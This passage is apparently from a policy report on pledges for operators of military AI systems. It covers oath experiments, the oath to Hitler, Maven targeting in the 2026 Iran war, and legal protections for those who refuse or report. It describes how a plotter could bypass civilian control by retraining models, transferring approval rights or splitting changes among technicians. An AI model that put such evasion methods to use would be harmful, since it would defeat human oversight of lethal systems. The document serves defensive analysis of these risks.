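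The second result, reported in a 2012 paper, was that people were more honest if they signed a declaration at the top of a form instead of at the bottom. Governments changed their forms in response. The paper's two laboratory studies had only 161 participants in total. *Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty* (Kristal, Whillans and colleagues, 2020) reported six studies with 5,794 people and found no effect. The 2020 team included all five of the original researchers.

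Kristal and colleagues also re-examined the paper's field experiment, in which 13,488 customers of a car insurer reported their mileage. The two groups' odometer readings had differed by about 15,000 miles before the experiment began, so something had gone wrong with the randomisation or the data. The journal retracted the paper in September 2021, as co-author Mazar records in *Living #100* (2023). Kristal and colleagues stress that they compared two places for a signature and did not test whether oaths work. Their result is still a reason not to expect much from a small change to paperwork, including the one suggested above for technicians' forms.

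### The Dutch bankers' oath

After the financial crisis, the Dutch government required senior bankers to swear an oath of integrity from 2013, and later extended the requirement to staff who deal with clients or take significant risks. DutchNews' *Bankers must uphold oath of integrity, says finance minister* (2016) reported research in which two thirds of the staff who had sworn the oath did not feel bound by it. The finance minister replied that people who broke it could face disciplinary proceedings and lose their jobs.

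In *The Banker's Oath And Financial Advice*, Weitzel and Kirchler (2022) measured what bankers did, which is more informative than what they said they felt. They sent professional auditors to ask 201 financial advisers for advice when the bank's interests conflicted with the customer's. Some auditors mentioned the bankers' oath first, some gave an ethical reminder that did not refer to the oath, and some gave no reminder.

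When advisers were not reminded of the oath, nearly half of their advice was against the customer's interest, according to slides on the study, also titled *The Banker's Oath And Financial Advice* (2021). Advisers were less likely to put the bank first when the auditor mentioned the oath, but the indirect reminder had no significant effect. The oath made less difference than Dutch regulators had expected.

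*Moral nudges and financial advice*, the study's registered design, compares reminders of the oath with no reminder. It has no group of advisers who had never sworn the oath, so it cannot show whether the oath itself improved Dutch banking. A customer who mentions the oath may also seem like someone who knows how to complain, and bankers can be punished for breaking it. NL Times' *Loan officer suspended as first Banker's Oath violator* reports that a disciplinary committee suspended a loan officer for six months after she looked up customers' records without a business reason.

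For military operators, the useful finding is that someone else mentioned the promise at the moment of decision. An officer under pressure to alter an AI system is unlikely to remind the technician he needs for the job of such a promise. The reminder would have to come from a colleague, or from the form or screen on which the technician makes the change.

### From small frauds to unlawful orders

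All of this evidence concerns people who could profit a little by cheating. In the tax game, the average participant earned 49 pence and could gain about 17 pence by hiding all of it. No superior told participants to cheat, and being honest didn't put their careers or safety at risk.

By contrast, an operator who receives an unlawful order usually gains nothing personally from the misconduct and may be punished for keeping his promise. His comrades may also see refusal as disloyal. The experimental figures are therefore poor estimates of how many operators would refuse. An oath's effect could be much smaller under threat. It could also be larger for someone who has trained for years in a profession that takes its oath seriously, because the 17 pence at stake in the experiments is too little to make most people think hard about who they are.

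Even if the figures carried over, an oath's usefulness would depend on how many people a plotter needs. Suppose five technicians each comply with an improper order at the rates in the tax game, 31.3% without an oath and 18.5% with the best one, and decide independently. If any one of them can make the change, the chance that at least one complies falls from 85% to 64%. If all five must take part, the chance that they all comply falls from 0.3% to 0.02%. A pledge is therefore a weak defence for a system that one person can alter, particularly since a plotter can choose whom to ask.

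### The oath to Hitler

On 2 August 1934, the day President Hindenburg died, the German armed forces began swearing a new oath. The defence minister, Werner von Blomberg, ordered it, apparently on his ministry's initiative rather than Hitler's. The oath, sworn by God, promised "unconditional obedience" to Adolf Hitler by name, as leader of the German Reich and people and supreme commander of the armed forces. Each soldier also promised to be ready to die for the oath at any time.

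The text contained no duty to a constitution or to the law. Under the Weimar Republic, soldiers had sworn loyalty to the constitution and promised to protect the state's lawful institutions and to obey the president and their superiors. The Nazi government had replaced that oath in December 1933 with a promise to serve the people and the fatherland, less than a year before soldiers began swearing loyalty to Hitler.

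Officers later gave the oath to Hitler as a reason for not joining the resistance. Field Marshal Erich von Manstein, whom conspirators approached in 1943, cited it in his memoir, *Lost Victories*. The conspirators also saw the oath as an obstacle. Many thought they had to kill Hitler rather than arrest him, partly because his death would release other soldiers from it. Field Marshal Günther von Kluge knew of the plot but refused to support it once he learned that Hitler had survived Claus von Stauffenberg's bomb on 20 July 1944.

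Kluge's behaviour is consistent with his feeling bound to Hitler for as long as Hitler lived, but also with fear, because a living Hitler could have him executed. Most of the evidence is ambiguous in the same way, and historians have long been unsure whether the oath was a cause of obedience or an excuse for it.

There are good reasons to doubt the generals who said they could not break their oath to Hitler. Many of them had earlier sworn to uphold the Weimar constitution and had done little to defend it. Some senior commanders also took large secret payments from Hitler, including Kluge, who received 250,000 Reichsmarks for his sixtieth birthday in 1942. Manstein gave more weight to his fear that a coup would make the front collapse than to his oath. After the war, citing the oath sounded more honourable than admitting to fear, ambition or agreement with Hitler's aims.

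The leading military conspirators had also sworn the oath. Stauffenberg, Henning von Tresckow and Ludwig Beck, a former chief of the army's general staff, decided that it did not bind them, and conspirators argued that Hitler had betrayed Germany first. So the oath did not make resistance impossible. But officers were struggling with it during the war, when they had no postwar reputation to protect, so those struggles are hard to dismiss as later excuses.

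The oath probably had most influence on officers who were undecided. Self-concept maintenance theory suggests that in the honesty experiments, a promise makes it harder for people to cheat and still think well of themselves. In Germany, the oath may instead have helped officers keep a good opinion of themselves while serving a criminal government, because they could describe obedience as keeping their word. It could also have given officers who were afraid to resist a respectable reason for doing what was safe. On this account, the oath was partly an excuse, but it still affected what officers did because some people will act badly only if they have an excuse.

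*Commitment to honesty oaths decreases dishonesty* found that commitment to another individual had no effect on dishonesty. The study measured cheating, so this doesn't show that a personal oath has no effect on obedience. Nobody has run an experiment on a personal oath to a dictator who can kill those who break it, so we have to rely on historical evidence.

An oath can thus strengthen obedience to a person as readily as loyalty to law. This is a danger for AI pledges, because the features that seem to make a pledge effective would also work for a faction. A commander could have his technicians promise, in specific language and just before each shift, to accept changes only from him and to discuss them with nobody outside the unit. Technicians who later had doubts would feel honour-bound to keep quiet.

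In 1952 the German prosecutor Fritz Bauer argued in a Braunschweig court that an oath of unconditional obedience to a man was immoral and void. He was prosecuting Otto Ernst Remer, an officer who had helped crush the 1944 plot against Hitler and later called the conspirators traitors. A pledge for operators could adopt Bauer's principle before a crisis by stating that no promise to a superior, including a promise of secrecy, releases an operator from the duty to report.

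## Whether operators can recognise a bypass of civilian authority

An operator who intends to keep a pledge still has to notice when someone asks him to break it. Military law gives him a test for unlawful orders, but courts developed it for crimes a soldier can see in front of him. An improper change to an AI system may look like routine work.

### The test for a manifestly unlawful order

Orders are presumed lawful unless they are manifestly unlawful, meaning that a person of ordinary understanding would clearly see that they are illegal. A soldier must refuse a manifestly unlawful order. American troops can face a court-martial for obeying an unlawful order or for disobeying a lawful one (The Conversation, *4 in 5 US troops surveyed understand duty to disobey illegal orders*, 2025).

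The best-known American case is that of William Calley, a lieutenant who took part in the massacre of villagers at My Lai in Vietnam in 1968. Calley said his captain had ordered the killings. The US Court of Military Appeals upheld his murder conviction in 1973, reasoning that anyone of ordinary understanding would have known that such an order was unlawful.

The test works for an order to shoot prisoners because the soldier already has the facts he needs. He can see that the prisoners are unarmed and in his power. It works much less well for these changes to an AI system:

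- **A changed permission.** A technician receives an instruction to let a certain account approve strikes. On most days this is lawful. Whether it is lawful today depends on who uses the account and who agreed to the change, and the instruction may mention neither.
- **A retrained model.** Nobody gives the operator an order. He logs in one morning and the system ranks targets differently. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, report that Pentagon strategy requires the adoption of frontier models within 30 days of release, so operators will often see the software behave in new ways for innocent reasons.
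- **A target list with no visible author.** An order to work through a list is ordinary. The operator could judge the entries better if he knew who had added each one and why, but he may see only a ranking.

The presumption of lawfulness helps whoever is behind the bypass, because an operator who is merely puzzled is legally safer if he complies.

The law on military AI gives operators few specific rules to check an instruction against. *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* (Lyngaas, 2026) reports that the law makes commanders responsible for lethal decisions but sets no explicit limits on where AI may be used in the "kill chain", the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it. The House Armed Services Committee wants the Pentagon to extend Directive 3000.09 to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How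 AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. That might give operators of target-selection software a written rule to compare with their instructions.

### What American troops say they would refuse

The Human Security Lab at the University of Massachusetts Amherst polled 818 active-duty American troops between 13 and 30 June 2025. Only 9% said they would "obey any order". Another 9% didn't know and 2% had no comment, which left about 80% who recognised a duty to disobey some orders.

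The researchers also asked the troops to describe unlawful orders in their own words. About a quarter wrote about orders that were "obviously wrong", "obviously criminal" or "obviously unconstitutional", which is close to the legal test. Just over 40% gave specific examples. Harming civilians was the most common, at 26%, and 15% named other violations, such as torturing prisoners or harming American troops.

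Most soldiers therefore seem to know the rule, and they associate it with violence. None of the answers that The Conversation quotes is about who may command a weapon or change its settings. More of the troops cited international law than American law as their standard. International law protects civilians and prisoners, but it largely leaves each state to decide who commands its forces. A soldier who checks an instruction against the Geneva Conventions might find nothing wrong with it, even if it helps a general take control of a drone fleet from the defence minister.

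The poll also tested whether thinking about the duty to disobey changes troops' answers. Asked whether they would follow an order to drop a nuclear bomb on a civilian city, 69% of troops who saw this question first said they would obey, compared with 56% of those who had first answered questions about that duty. In another question, an explicit reminder that shooting civilians violates international law raised willingness to disobey by 8 percentage points.

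This supports putting a reminder where the operator makes the decision, as the study of Dutch bankers did. But more than half of the troops who had just thought about unlawful orders still said they would bomb the city. Recognising a rule in general is easier than applying it to an order, even when the victims are obvious. The troops were also only predicting what they would do. In a column quoted in UMass Amherst's *Carpenter Pens Column on Unlawful Orders*, Charli Carpenter, who directs the lab, calls it "a murkier question" whether troops would actually disobey.

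### Maven and the Iran campaign

The 2026 war on Iran provides the best public evidence of how people review an AI system's output in combat. US Central Command, which ran the campaign, used Claude through Palantir's Maven platform to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to Kane and Chaudhry. Maven combines more than 150 data inputs, identifies possible targets and puts them into a workflow for commanders to consider.

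Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators that "humans make decisions" and that AI was not making lethal ones. Public information supports him in a narrow sense, since the target review process had stages after Maven's. It is much less clear how closely anyone examined each target.

On 28 February, the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the town of Minab, killing more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. Iranian state media reported that at least 168 children died. The school stood on land that had once been part of a military compound, but satellite images show that walls separated it from the base by 2017.

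The fullest account is a Bloomberg investigation, published in the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Unnamed officials, some of them involved in the Pentagon's internal inquiry, told Bloomberg that the site entered Maven with an old classification as a Revolutionary Guard facility and emerged as a recommended target for the first day. An earlier New York Times report, summarised in The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*, found that targeting officials had relied on imagery about seven years old.

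Nobody from the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams reviewed the site. Hegseth had cut those teams by roughly 90%, and Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. Their reviews had become routine but were not mandatory, and the officials could not say whether one would have raised doubts about the school.

AI's share of the blame is disputed. The officials said some personnel relied too much on Maven and expected it to flag stale intelligence. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Both could be right if the software did what its contract required but its users assumed it did more. The published accounts do not establish whether Claude played any part in selecting the school. A UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, but the Pentagon has not published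 its own findings. In October, The Straits Times reported that officials intended to withhold them until after the November midterms (*Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*).

On this evidence, Minab was a targeting error, not a bypass of civilian control. Central Command was carrying out the overwhelming air assault that the administration had ordered, and nobody appears to have used Maven to evade the civilian leadership. Whether a strike bypasses civilian control is a separate question from whether it hits the right target or is a crime.

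The two can nevertheless look the same to a reviewer. Suppose an aide to a plotting general enters an opposition leader's house in the database as an enemy command post. Reviewers would see a site with a military classification, as the reviewers at Minab did. Those reviewers missed a mistake that nobody was trying to hide, and the aide would presumably remove any evidence that contradicted his entry. But we can't infer from one failure how often reviewers catch false entries, since the public rarely hears about the targets they reject.

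### Why an operator may miss a bypass

**Each person sees only part of the evidence.** An American analyst noticed changes at the Minab site as early as 2019, but recorded them in a system not connected to the main intelligence database. The people choosing targets did not have this evidence. The dispute between the officials and Palantir suggests that it was also unclear who was responsible for noticing the problem.

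A plotter could deliberately divide the work so that no technician does anything manifestly unlawful. One might create an account, a second give it approval rights and a third assign drones to it. Combining systems might help, because one operator can then see more of the whole. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said that people used to move detections by hand between eight or nine systems that Maven has replaced. But each of those people also had a chance to notice something odd and ask about it, and combining the systems may remove some of those chances.

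An operator usually cannot tell from a recommendation whether the model ranked a site highly because of the evidence or because someone had trained it to do so. Fluent writing doesn't show that an answer is sound, either. Kane and Chaudhry cite HalluLens, a 2025 benchmark on which leading models invented answers to roughly 27% to 85% of short factual questions. Those models are now old, and factual quizzes are not targeting, so the results are weak evidence of Maven's error rate, but they do show that models can state false things as smoothly as true ones.

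An operator is unlikely to find out during a mission who influenced an AI system, because it can be difficult to establish whether AI was used at all, even afterwards with time to investigate. According to *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* (Hehir, 2026), the Pentagon said it could not determine whether AI had been used in reportedly AI-enabled strikes that killed civilians in Iraq in 2024.

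**Approvals come faster than people can check them.** In past conflicts, staff took hours to prepare lists of proposed targets. People involved in the Pentagon's review told Bloomberg that Maven condensed much of that work into several minutes before the attack on Iran. A thousand targets in 24 hours averages one every 86 seconds, although staff worked in parallel and prepared many targets in advance, so this is not the time they spent on each one. A serious review of 1,000 targets, at ten minutes each, would take about 167 hours, or four working weeks for the one person left on Central Command's civilian-harm team.

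In 2024, +972 Magazine reported, citing unnamed intelligence officers, that Israeli personnel in the Gaza war had spent about 20 seconds on a target before approving a recommendation from a system called Lavender. According to The Cove, the Israeli military called the magazine's figures "baseless in fact". In September 2026, witnesses told the US Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

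Speed is probably a bigger obstacle to spotting a bypass than to spotting an error. A reviewer can sometimes see an error in the imagery on his screen. To check whether the right person authorised a change, he generally has to look outside the targeting system or contact another office, and a 20-second review is too short for a phone call.

**People tend to defer to automated recommendations even when they are wrong**, which is called automation bias. *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement* (Brittain-Hale and Soldaat, 2026) cites research in which people accepted such recommendations 60% to 80% of the time, even when they were demonstrably incorrect. The paper does not describe the tasks involved, so the figure is a poor guide to how often a military operator would accept a bad recommendation.

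Officers' attitudes to AI involve more than trust. *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* (Lushenko, 2023) describes an October 2023 survey of officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges. Lushenko randomly assigned them to read about an AI system used for either tactical or strategic decisions, under either human or machine oversight. A baseline group read a scenario that specified neither. The officers then rated their trust in the system and their support for it from one to five.

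The officers were generally distrustful. Compared with the baseline, trust was 18.8% lower for strategic AI under machine oversight and 10.5% lower for strategic AI under human oversight. But for tactical AI under machine oversight, officers supported the technology more than they trusted it. Lushenko suggests that they may feel obliged to accept forms of warfare that go against their preferences. His sample was not representative of the American military, and he surveyed it before the recent spread of these systems. Still, the finding matters for pledges, because an officer's private doubts are not a safeguard if he approves the system anyway.

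Officers with more education trusted the systems less, so training may make operators more sceptical. But it would need to cover more than accuracy. Lushenko defines trust as the belief that a technology will reliably perform as expected in pursuit of shared goals, and operators can observe only the reliability. If a system has been right 500 times, its operator has good reason to expect it to be accurate, but no evidence about who controls it.

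Software may also help people notice mistakes. After Minab, Palantir added features to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies, and a person familiar with the work said the features had already caught some. Such features are useful against a bypass only if the plotters cannot alter them.

### A technician and a new account

In a hypothetical case, a contractor's technician manages accounts on a military AI system. At two in the morning, a colonel's office gives him an hour to move the approval rights for twelve armed drones from the duty commander's account to a new account called OPS-17.

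There are many innocent explanations. The duty commander may be going off shift, the unit may be reorganising, or someone may have stolen a password. But the colonel may also be taking the drones away from a commander who answers to the defence minister. The instruction would read the same in every case, and nothing about it is manifestly unlawful. To judge it, the technician would need answers to these questions:

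| What he needs to know | What could tell him |
|---|---|
| Who uses OPS-17, and is it a person or a program? | A register that links every account to a named person and post |
| May that user approve strikes? | A current list of approvers, signed by the civilian minister's office |
| Did the proper office authorise this transfer? | An authorisation he can check without going through the colonel |
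| Does the duty commander know he is losing the rights? | A call to the commander, on a number from the official directory |
| What else has changed tonight? | A shared record of changes to accounts, limits and logs |
| What happens if he waits? | A written rule for urgent transfers, and practice in using it |

The call to the duty commander may be the most useful check, because it takes little effort and a plotter would find it hard to fake. The record of other changes helps when each technician sees only part of a bypass. For example, a new account looks harmless on its own, but less so if another technician has just raised the number of strikes that a single account can approve.

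Training would have to teach the technician that moving approval rights changes who commands a weapon, even though the procedure resembles any other account update. Some drills could follow a proposal in The Cove, in which the operator reads out the recommendation, the model's identity, its confidence score and the origin of its data before a strike, and the commander acknowledges each item. For a transfer, the technician could read the old user, the new user and the authorisation number to a second person. The same article proposes that Australia consider repeating its legal review when a decision-support model is updated, retrained or replaced. The reviews would leave a record that an operator could check if the system started to behave differently.

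Records are also better than suspicion because genuine plots are rare. Suppose that one transfer in 10,000 is part of a bypass, and that a technician relying on instinct catches 90% of bypasses but raises a false alarm on 1% of innocent transfers. In 10,000 transfers he would raise about 100 false alarms and, on average, 0.9 true ones, so less than 1% of his alarms would be right. If he checked the register instead, and caught the same share of bypasses but raised only one false alarm per 10,000 innocent transfers, about 47% of his alarms would be right. These rates are invented, but they illustrate why he should check a suspicion, and leave the existing approver in place while he does so.

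Asking for an authorisation number is also easier for a technician than accusing a colonel of plotting, though a hostile superior may punish him even for asking. The checks depend on accurate records that a plotter can't rewrite. If the minister himself wants to use the drones against his political opponents, he can sign the authorisation and every record will match. The technician could then discover the bypass only by learning what the drones are for, and people who manage accounts don't usually see the missions.

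## What happens to those who refuse or report

An operator who suspects that civilian control is being bypassed can take several steps before refusing outright. These steps have very different consequences under military law, and those consequences affect whether someone who has taken a pledge will be willing to act.

### The operator's choices

Consider again the technician who has an hour to move the approval rights for twelve armed drones to a new account. He has at least six options:

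| Choice | What it can achieve | What it risks |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for clarification | Reveals an honest mistake | Warns a plotter; annoys a superior |
| Seek legal advice | Gives him an informed opinion and evidence of good faith | Uses up time; the lawyer may answer to the same commander |
| Ask for the order in writing | Makes a named person responsible | Does nothing if that person is willing to sign |
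| Report | Informs someone who may be able to stop the change | Reprisal; help may come too late |
| Refuse | Stops the change if nobody else can make it | Court-martial; the colonel may simply ask someone else |
| Resign | Ends his own part in it | Removes the person most likely to object |

The first three options carry the least risk for him, and he can combine them. A plotting colonel may back down if he has to sign something a prosecutor could later read, but a president with the authority to approve the change doesn't have that worry.

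Legal advice is less reliable when the lawyer isn't independent. Most American military lawyers advise commanders. Defense Secretary Hegseth dismissed the top lawyers of the Army and the Air Force in February 2025, which may have made their subordinates more reluctant to contradict him. A contractor's technician would probably reach a company lawyer, who represents the company rather than the technician.

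Service members cannot resign quickly. Enlisted soldiers generally have to serve out their contracts, and an officer's resignation takes effect only when the service accepts it. A contractor can leave the same day, but that won't stop plotters who need only one technician, because they will ask another.

Soldiers can also resist unofficially by complying slowly, as some South Korean soldiers did during the martial-law attempt of December 2024. This is safer than open refusal because it is easy to deny. But it leaves no record of an objection, and officers can use it just as easily to obstruct a lawful policy.

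### The penalty for disobedience

Under the Uniform Code of Military Justice, an American service member who wilfully disobeys a superior officer's lawful command faces up to five years in prison, a dishonourable discharge and the loss of all pay. In wartime the maximum penalty is death. Failing to obey other lawful orders usually carries a shorter sentence. Courts-martial rarely impose the maximum. Terrence Lakin, an Army doctor who refused to deploy, was sentenced to six months in prison and lost his commission.

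All of these offences require a lawful order, so someone who refuses an unlawful one has committed no crime. But he has to overcome the presumption that the order was lawful. Michael New, an Army medic, failed to do so after he refused in 1995 to wear United Nations insignia for a mission in Macedonia, and a court-martial gave him a bad-conduct discharge. The highest military appeals court upheld his conviction in 2001 and held that the judge decides whether an order was lawful, not the panel of service members who serve as the jury. An operator who refuses an order therefore cannot count on sympathetic peers to decide whether it was lawful.

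The law treats people who comply much more leniently. A soldier who carries out an unlawful order can usually plead obedience as a defence, unless he knew the order was unlawful or it was manifestly so. Suppose the technician is 90% sure that a change is unlawful, but its illegality isn't plain. If he refuses, he has a 10% chance of being wrong and facing up to five years in prison, so his expected sentence is at most six months. If he complies, he will probably face no punishment. His expected sentence is therefore longer if he refuses, even though he is probably right.

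### Lawful orders that seem to threaten the constitution

Some orders may help someone escape civilian control without breaking any law. Shulkitas (2026), in *The Discipline of Refusal*, points out that American military doctrine has a clear rule for manifestly unlawful orders but no comparable rule for lawful orders like these. He is concerned with what he calls constitutional corrosion, in which officials use lawful powers to disable an institution's independent function, or to turn loyalty to an office into loyalty to a person or party. He compares it to welding a ship's hull, where someone watching sees only small, ordinary seams until the ship is complete.

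A defence ministry might give the president's office direct access to an AI model used for military intelligence, then put a political appointee in charge of the model's logs, and later keep those logs for a week instead of five years. Each step could be lawful and have a sensible justification, and different technicians might carry them out.

Shulkitas thinks officers should raise concerns about such orders in writing rather than refuse them or resign. Under a duty he calls "deliberative friction", an officer with a credible constitutional concern would write to the commander and send a copy to an inspector general (an official who investigates complaints inside the department). The commander would still decide whether to go ahead. Each officer may have seen only part of a pattern, but an institution that receives several reports can check whether they fit together.

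This suits AI systems well, because a plotter is likely to divide the work. It would also extend the worked pledge, whose reporting duty applies only when someone asks an operator to break one of the other promises. A memo to an inspector general can help against a faction that gathers exclusive access over several months, but it will not stop a coup that takes one night. The inspector general must also be free to act. President Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general and more than a dozen others in January 2025, so a second copy of the memo should go to the legislature.

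### Which reports the law protects

A federal statute known as Section 1034 already protects American service members' lawful communications with Congress and inspectors general. It bars superiors from punishing service members for these communications with, for example, a bad evaluation or a transfer. The protection covers information that a service member reasonably believes is evidence of lawbreaking or abuse of authority, even if he is mistaken. An operator who sends classified material to someone without clearance may lose this protection.

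Section 1034 protects someone who reports an order, but it does not excuse him from carrying it out. The technician could lawfully write to a senator at 2:10 and still commit an offence at 3:00 by not moving the drones. The Pentagon also handles most remedies for reprisal. An inspector general investigates, the service's secretary decides what to correct, and the defense secretary conducts the final review, even if he is responsible for the bypass.

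Civilians have different protections, and in some respects better ones:

- **Pentagon civil servants** may refuse an order that would require them to break a law, rule or regulation, and a separate statute forbids their managers to punish them for it. Soldiers have no equivalent.
- **Employees of defence contractors and subcontractors** can report lawbreaking connected with a contract to Congress, an inspector general or certain managers. If the inspector general doesn't help, they can sue their employer before a jury. Congress wrote this law for people who disclose wrongdoing, so it may not protect someone who only declines to do the work, and it leaves out much intelligence work.
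- **Engineers at a model company** can use the same law if the company holds a defence contract and the problem concerns that contract. An engineer who finds a secret loyalty in a general-purpose model, before any sale to the military, may fall outside it. California's 2025 law on frontier AI protects some employees who report catastrophic risks, but its definition of those risks excludes lawful federal activity.

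A contractor who refuses generally faces less legal danger than a soldier, because his employer can dismiss him but not court-martial him. The difference shrinks if he accompanies troops on operations, where military law can also apply to civilians.

Germany's parliamentary commissioner for the armed forces works outside the defence ministry. The constitution provides for the office, and the Bundestag elects its holder. Soldiers can write to the commissioner without telling a superior, and superiors may not punish them for writing. The commissioner can demand files from the ministry, visit units without notice and refer a case to prosecutors, but cannot countermand an order. The office does not act on anonymous letters, though it can keep a soldier's name confidential. A software company's staff do not have the soldiers' right to write to the commissioner.

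### Major Hering's question

Harold Hering's case shows that just asking a question can have serious consequences. Hering, an Air Force major who had flown rescue helicopters in Vietnam, was training in 1973 to command a nuclear missile crew. According to Slate's *An unsung hero of the nuclear age* (2011), he asked his instructors how any crewman can know that a launch order "is lawful, legitimate, and comes from a sane president".

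The Air Force took Hering off the course and began to discharge him for failing to show acceptable qualities of leadership. He contested the discharge before a board of inquiry, arguing that he had a need to know whether a launch order was legal. The Air Force held that judging this went beyond a crew member's duties. Hering lost, left the service in the mid-1970s and later worked as a long-distance truck driver.

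He had not disobeyed an order. He asked his question during training, when there was time to answer it. The Air Force had a serious concern, since a nuclear deterrent is less credible if crews might stop to assess the president's mental health. But it could have explained what checks existed before an order reached the crew, and reassigned him if he was still not satisfied. Removing him probably taught other crew members not to ask.

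Slate calls it a question with "no good answer", and that is still roughly true. The codes that accompany a launch order can prove where it came from, but not that the president had a lawful reason to send it. The authorisation numbers that the technician would check have the same limit. A pledge should acknowledge this limit, specify whether operators are responsible for checking where an order came from or whether there was a lawful reason for it, and protect anyone who asks the other question.

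### The video on illegal orders and the case against Senator Kelly

On 18 November 2025, six Democratic members of Congress published a video addressed to the military: Senators Mark Kelly and Elissa Slotkin and Representatives Jason Crow, Maggie Goodlander, Chris Deluzio and Chrissy Houlahan. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can DOD Limit Retirees' Speech?*, five were veterans and one was a former CIA officer. Kelly, a retired Navy captain and astronaut, said, "Our laws are clear. You can refuse illegal orders."

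The lawmakers did not name a particular order in the video. The administration was then sending National Guard troops to American cities and striking boats that it said carried drugs, and critics disputed the legality of both. President Trump called the lawmakers' statements "SEDITIOUS BEHAVIOR, punishable by DEATH!" Federal prosecutors tried to charge all six under a law against encouraging insubordination in the armed forces, but a grand jury refused to indict them in February 2026, as CBS News' *Judge blocks Pentagon from downgrading Sen. Mark Kelly's military rank, pay* (2026) describes.

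The Pentagon could act only against Kelly, because he was the only one of the six who drew military retirement pay. Hegseth first threatened to recall him to active duty for a court-martial. On 5 January 2026, Hegseth issued a formal censure and started proceedings that could have lowered Kelly's retired rank and pension. The censure also covered Kelly's criticism of the boat strikes, the Guard deployments and the dismissal of senior officers, according to The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Mark Kelly v. Pete Hegseth* (2026). The censure warned that Kelly might face prosecution if he continued.

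Kelly sued a week later, and on 12 February Judge Richard Leon blocked the punishment while the case proceeds. Leon found in his *Memorandum Opinion* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2026) that Kelly was likely to win his claim that Hegseth had retaliated against protected speech. The Pentagon had argued that Kelly should first use the Navy's own appeals process. Leon thought that would probably be futile, because Hegseth had issued the censure and would have the final word on any appeal. An operator who complains of reprisal under Section 1034 may have the same difficulty.

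Hegseth appealed. At the hearing on 7 May 2026, two of the three judges were sceptical of the government, and the third, Karen Henderson, seemed at least partly sympathetic to it, according to Cole's *Appeals court appears poised to reject Hegseth's bid to punish Mark Kelly* (2026). The appeal was still pending in November 2026, when the House of Representatives shelved articles of impeachment that accused Hegseth of retaliating against Kelly, among other things (*Hegseth ouster stalls, but Kelly feud goes on*).

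The parties disagree about what Kelly told the troops. The government's lawyer argued that his later criticism of military decisions showed he had been urging them to disobey lawful orders (Bloomberg Government's *Court Leans to Mark Kelly Over Pentagon in Free-Speech Fight*). Judge Cornelia Pillard answered that "he never did say those words", which Just Security's *Lessons from the Pentagon's Empty Case Against Mark Kelly* treats as enough to defeat the Pentagon's case. But Kelly had told CNN that he would have refused to carry out a reported second strike on the survivors of a boat attack. Advice to refuse illegal orders is useful only if it specifies which orders are illegal, but a government is most likely to call the advice incitement when it is that specific.

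Leon's ruling would do little to protect a serving operator. He relied on the difference between retired and active-duty personnel, and accepted that the military can punish active-duty personnel for speech that undermines the chain of command. He cited *Parker v. Levy* (1974), in which the Supreme Court upheld the court-martial of an Army captain who had encouraged soldiers to refuse to fight in Vietnam, and the case of a reserve officer disciplined for urging members of his squadron to disregard orders. The technician therefore has some protection if he writes to a senator, but takes a much greater risk if he tells another technician not to make the change.

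The case may also discourage people who were never parties to it. Forty-one retired officers told Leon that many veterans were staying out of public debate for fear of reprisal, according to States United's *Kelly v. Hegseth* (2026). Their brief supported Kelly, so it is not neutral evidence, but the fear is plausible, because a sergeant who has watched the Pentagon pursue a sitting senator's pension has reason to wonder what it could do to him.

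### Whether a duty to refuse damages discipline

Hegseth's censure accused Kelly of undermining the chain of command and creating confusion about duty. The second charge has some merit, because viewers of the video learned that they could refuse illegal orders but not which orders were illegal. Some may have concluded that they could refuse to deploy to an American city while courts were still considering whether the deployments were lawful.

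The wider objection is that a military which gets used to refusing orders acquires a veto that voters never gave it. Shulkitas cites a warning by Risa Brooks, Jim Golby and Heidi Urben that American officers are increasingly willing to choose which lawful orders to follow. He writes that "a force swift to refuse is a catastrophe waiting for an opportunity". A general who refused a minister's lawful instruction to give up control of a drone fleet could cite a loosely worded pledge in his defence.

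American military academies already teach the duty to refuse unlawful orders, as Judges Pillard and Florence Pan both pointed out at the hearing. Rizzo's *Judge halts Hegseth's bid to punish Sen. Kelly for video message* reports that Kelly's lawyers cited a speech on the subject that Hegseth himself gave in 2016. Decades of teaching the rule have not made American forces unmanageable. Most of the risk comes from a broad duty that leaves each person to decide what threatens the constitution.

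A narrow duty with a clear reporting channel should do less harm. In the earlier example, a technician who relied on instinct raised about 100 false alarms in 10,000 transfers. If he refused each time, he would disobey 100 lawful orders, whereas a five-minute call each time would cause a little over eight hours of delay in total and involve no disobedience. Without a formal channel, people may improvise rather than simply obey. General Milley had no settled procedure for dealing with his fears about President Trump, so he improvised one that people still argue about.

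This reply works best when the civilian authorities are honest and someone below them is not, because the call then reaches a person who wants to know. If the president ordered the bypass, the official who answers the call may tell the technician to go ahead. The technician must then either comply or refuse without the channel's support. A narrow pledge would make that choice rarer but wouldn't remove it.

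### Making refusal cheaper

A pledge could do the most to protect people who refuse orders by changing what counts as disobedience. Suppose a statute included this rule: "An operator may hold a change for up to 30 minutes while he checks its authorisation, and commits no offence if he does so in good faith." If a technician held a change ordered by a colonel, the colonel would have to show that he had authority to give the order, and the technician would no longer have to prove that it was unlawful.

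The rule needs an exception, because a plotter could use it too. If the minister is trying to take drones away from a mutinous commander, a technician who sides with the commander could use the rule to delay the transfer by half an hour. Instructions that only remove someone's approval rights should take effect at once, while those that grant rights can wait. This might briefly leave the drones with no approver. That is usually tolerable in peacetime but could be disastrous during an attack, so the wartime settings that the ministry approves in advance would have to name a substitute.

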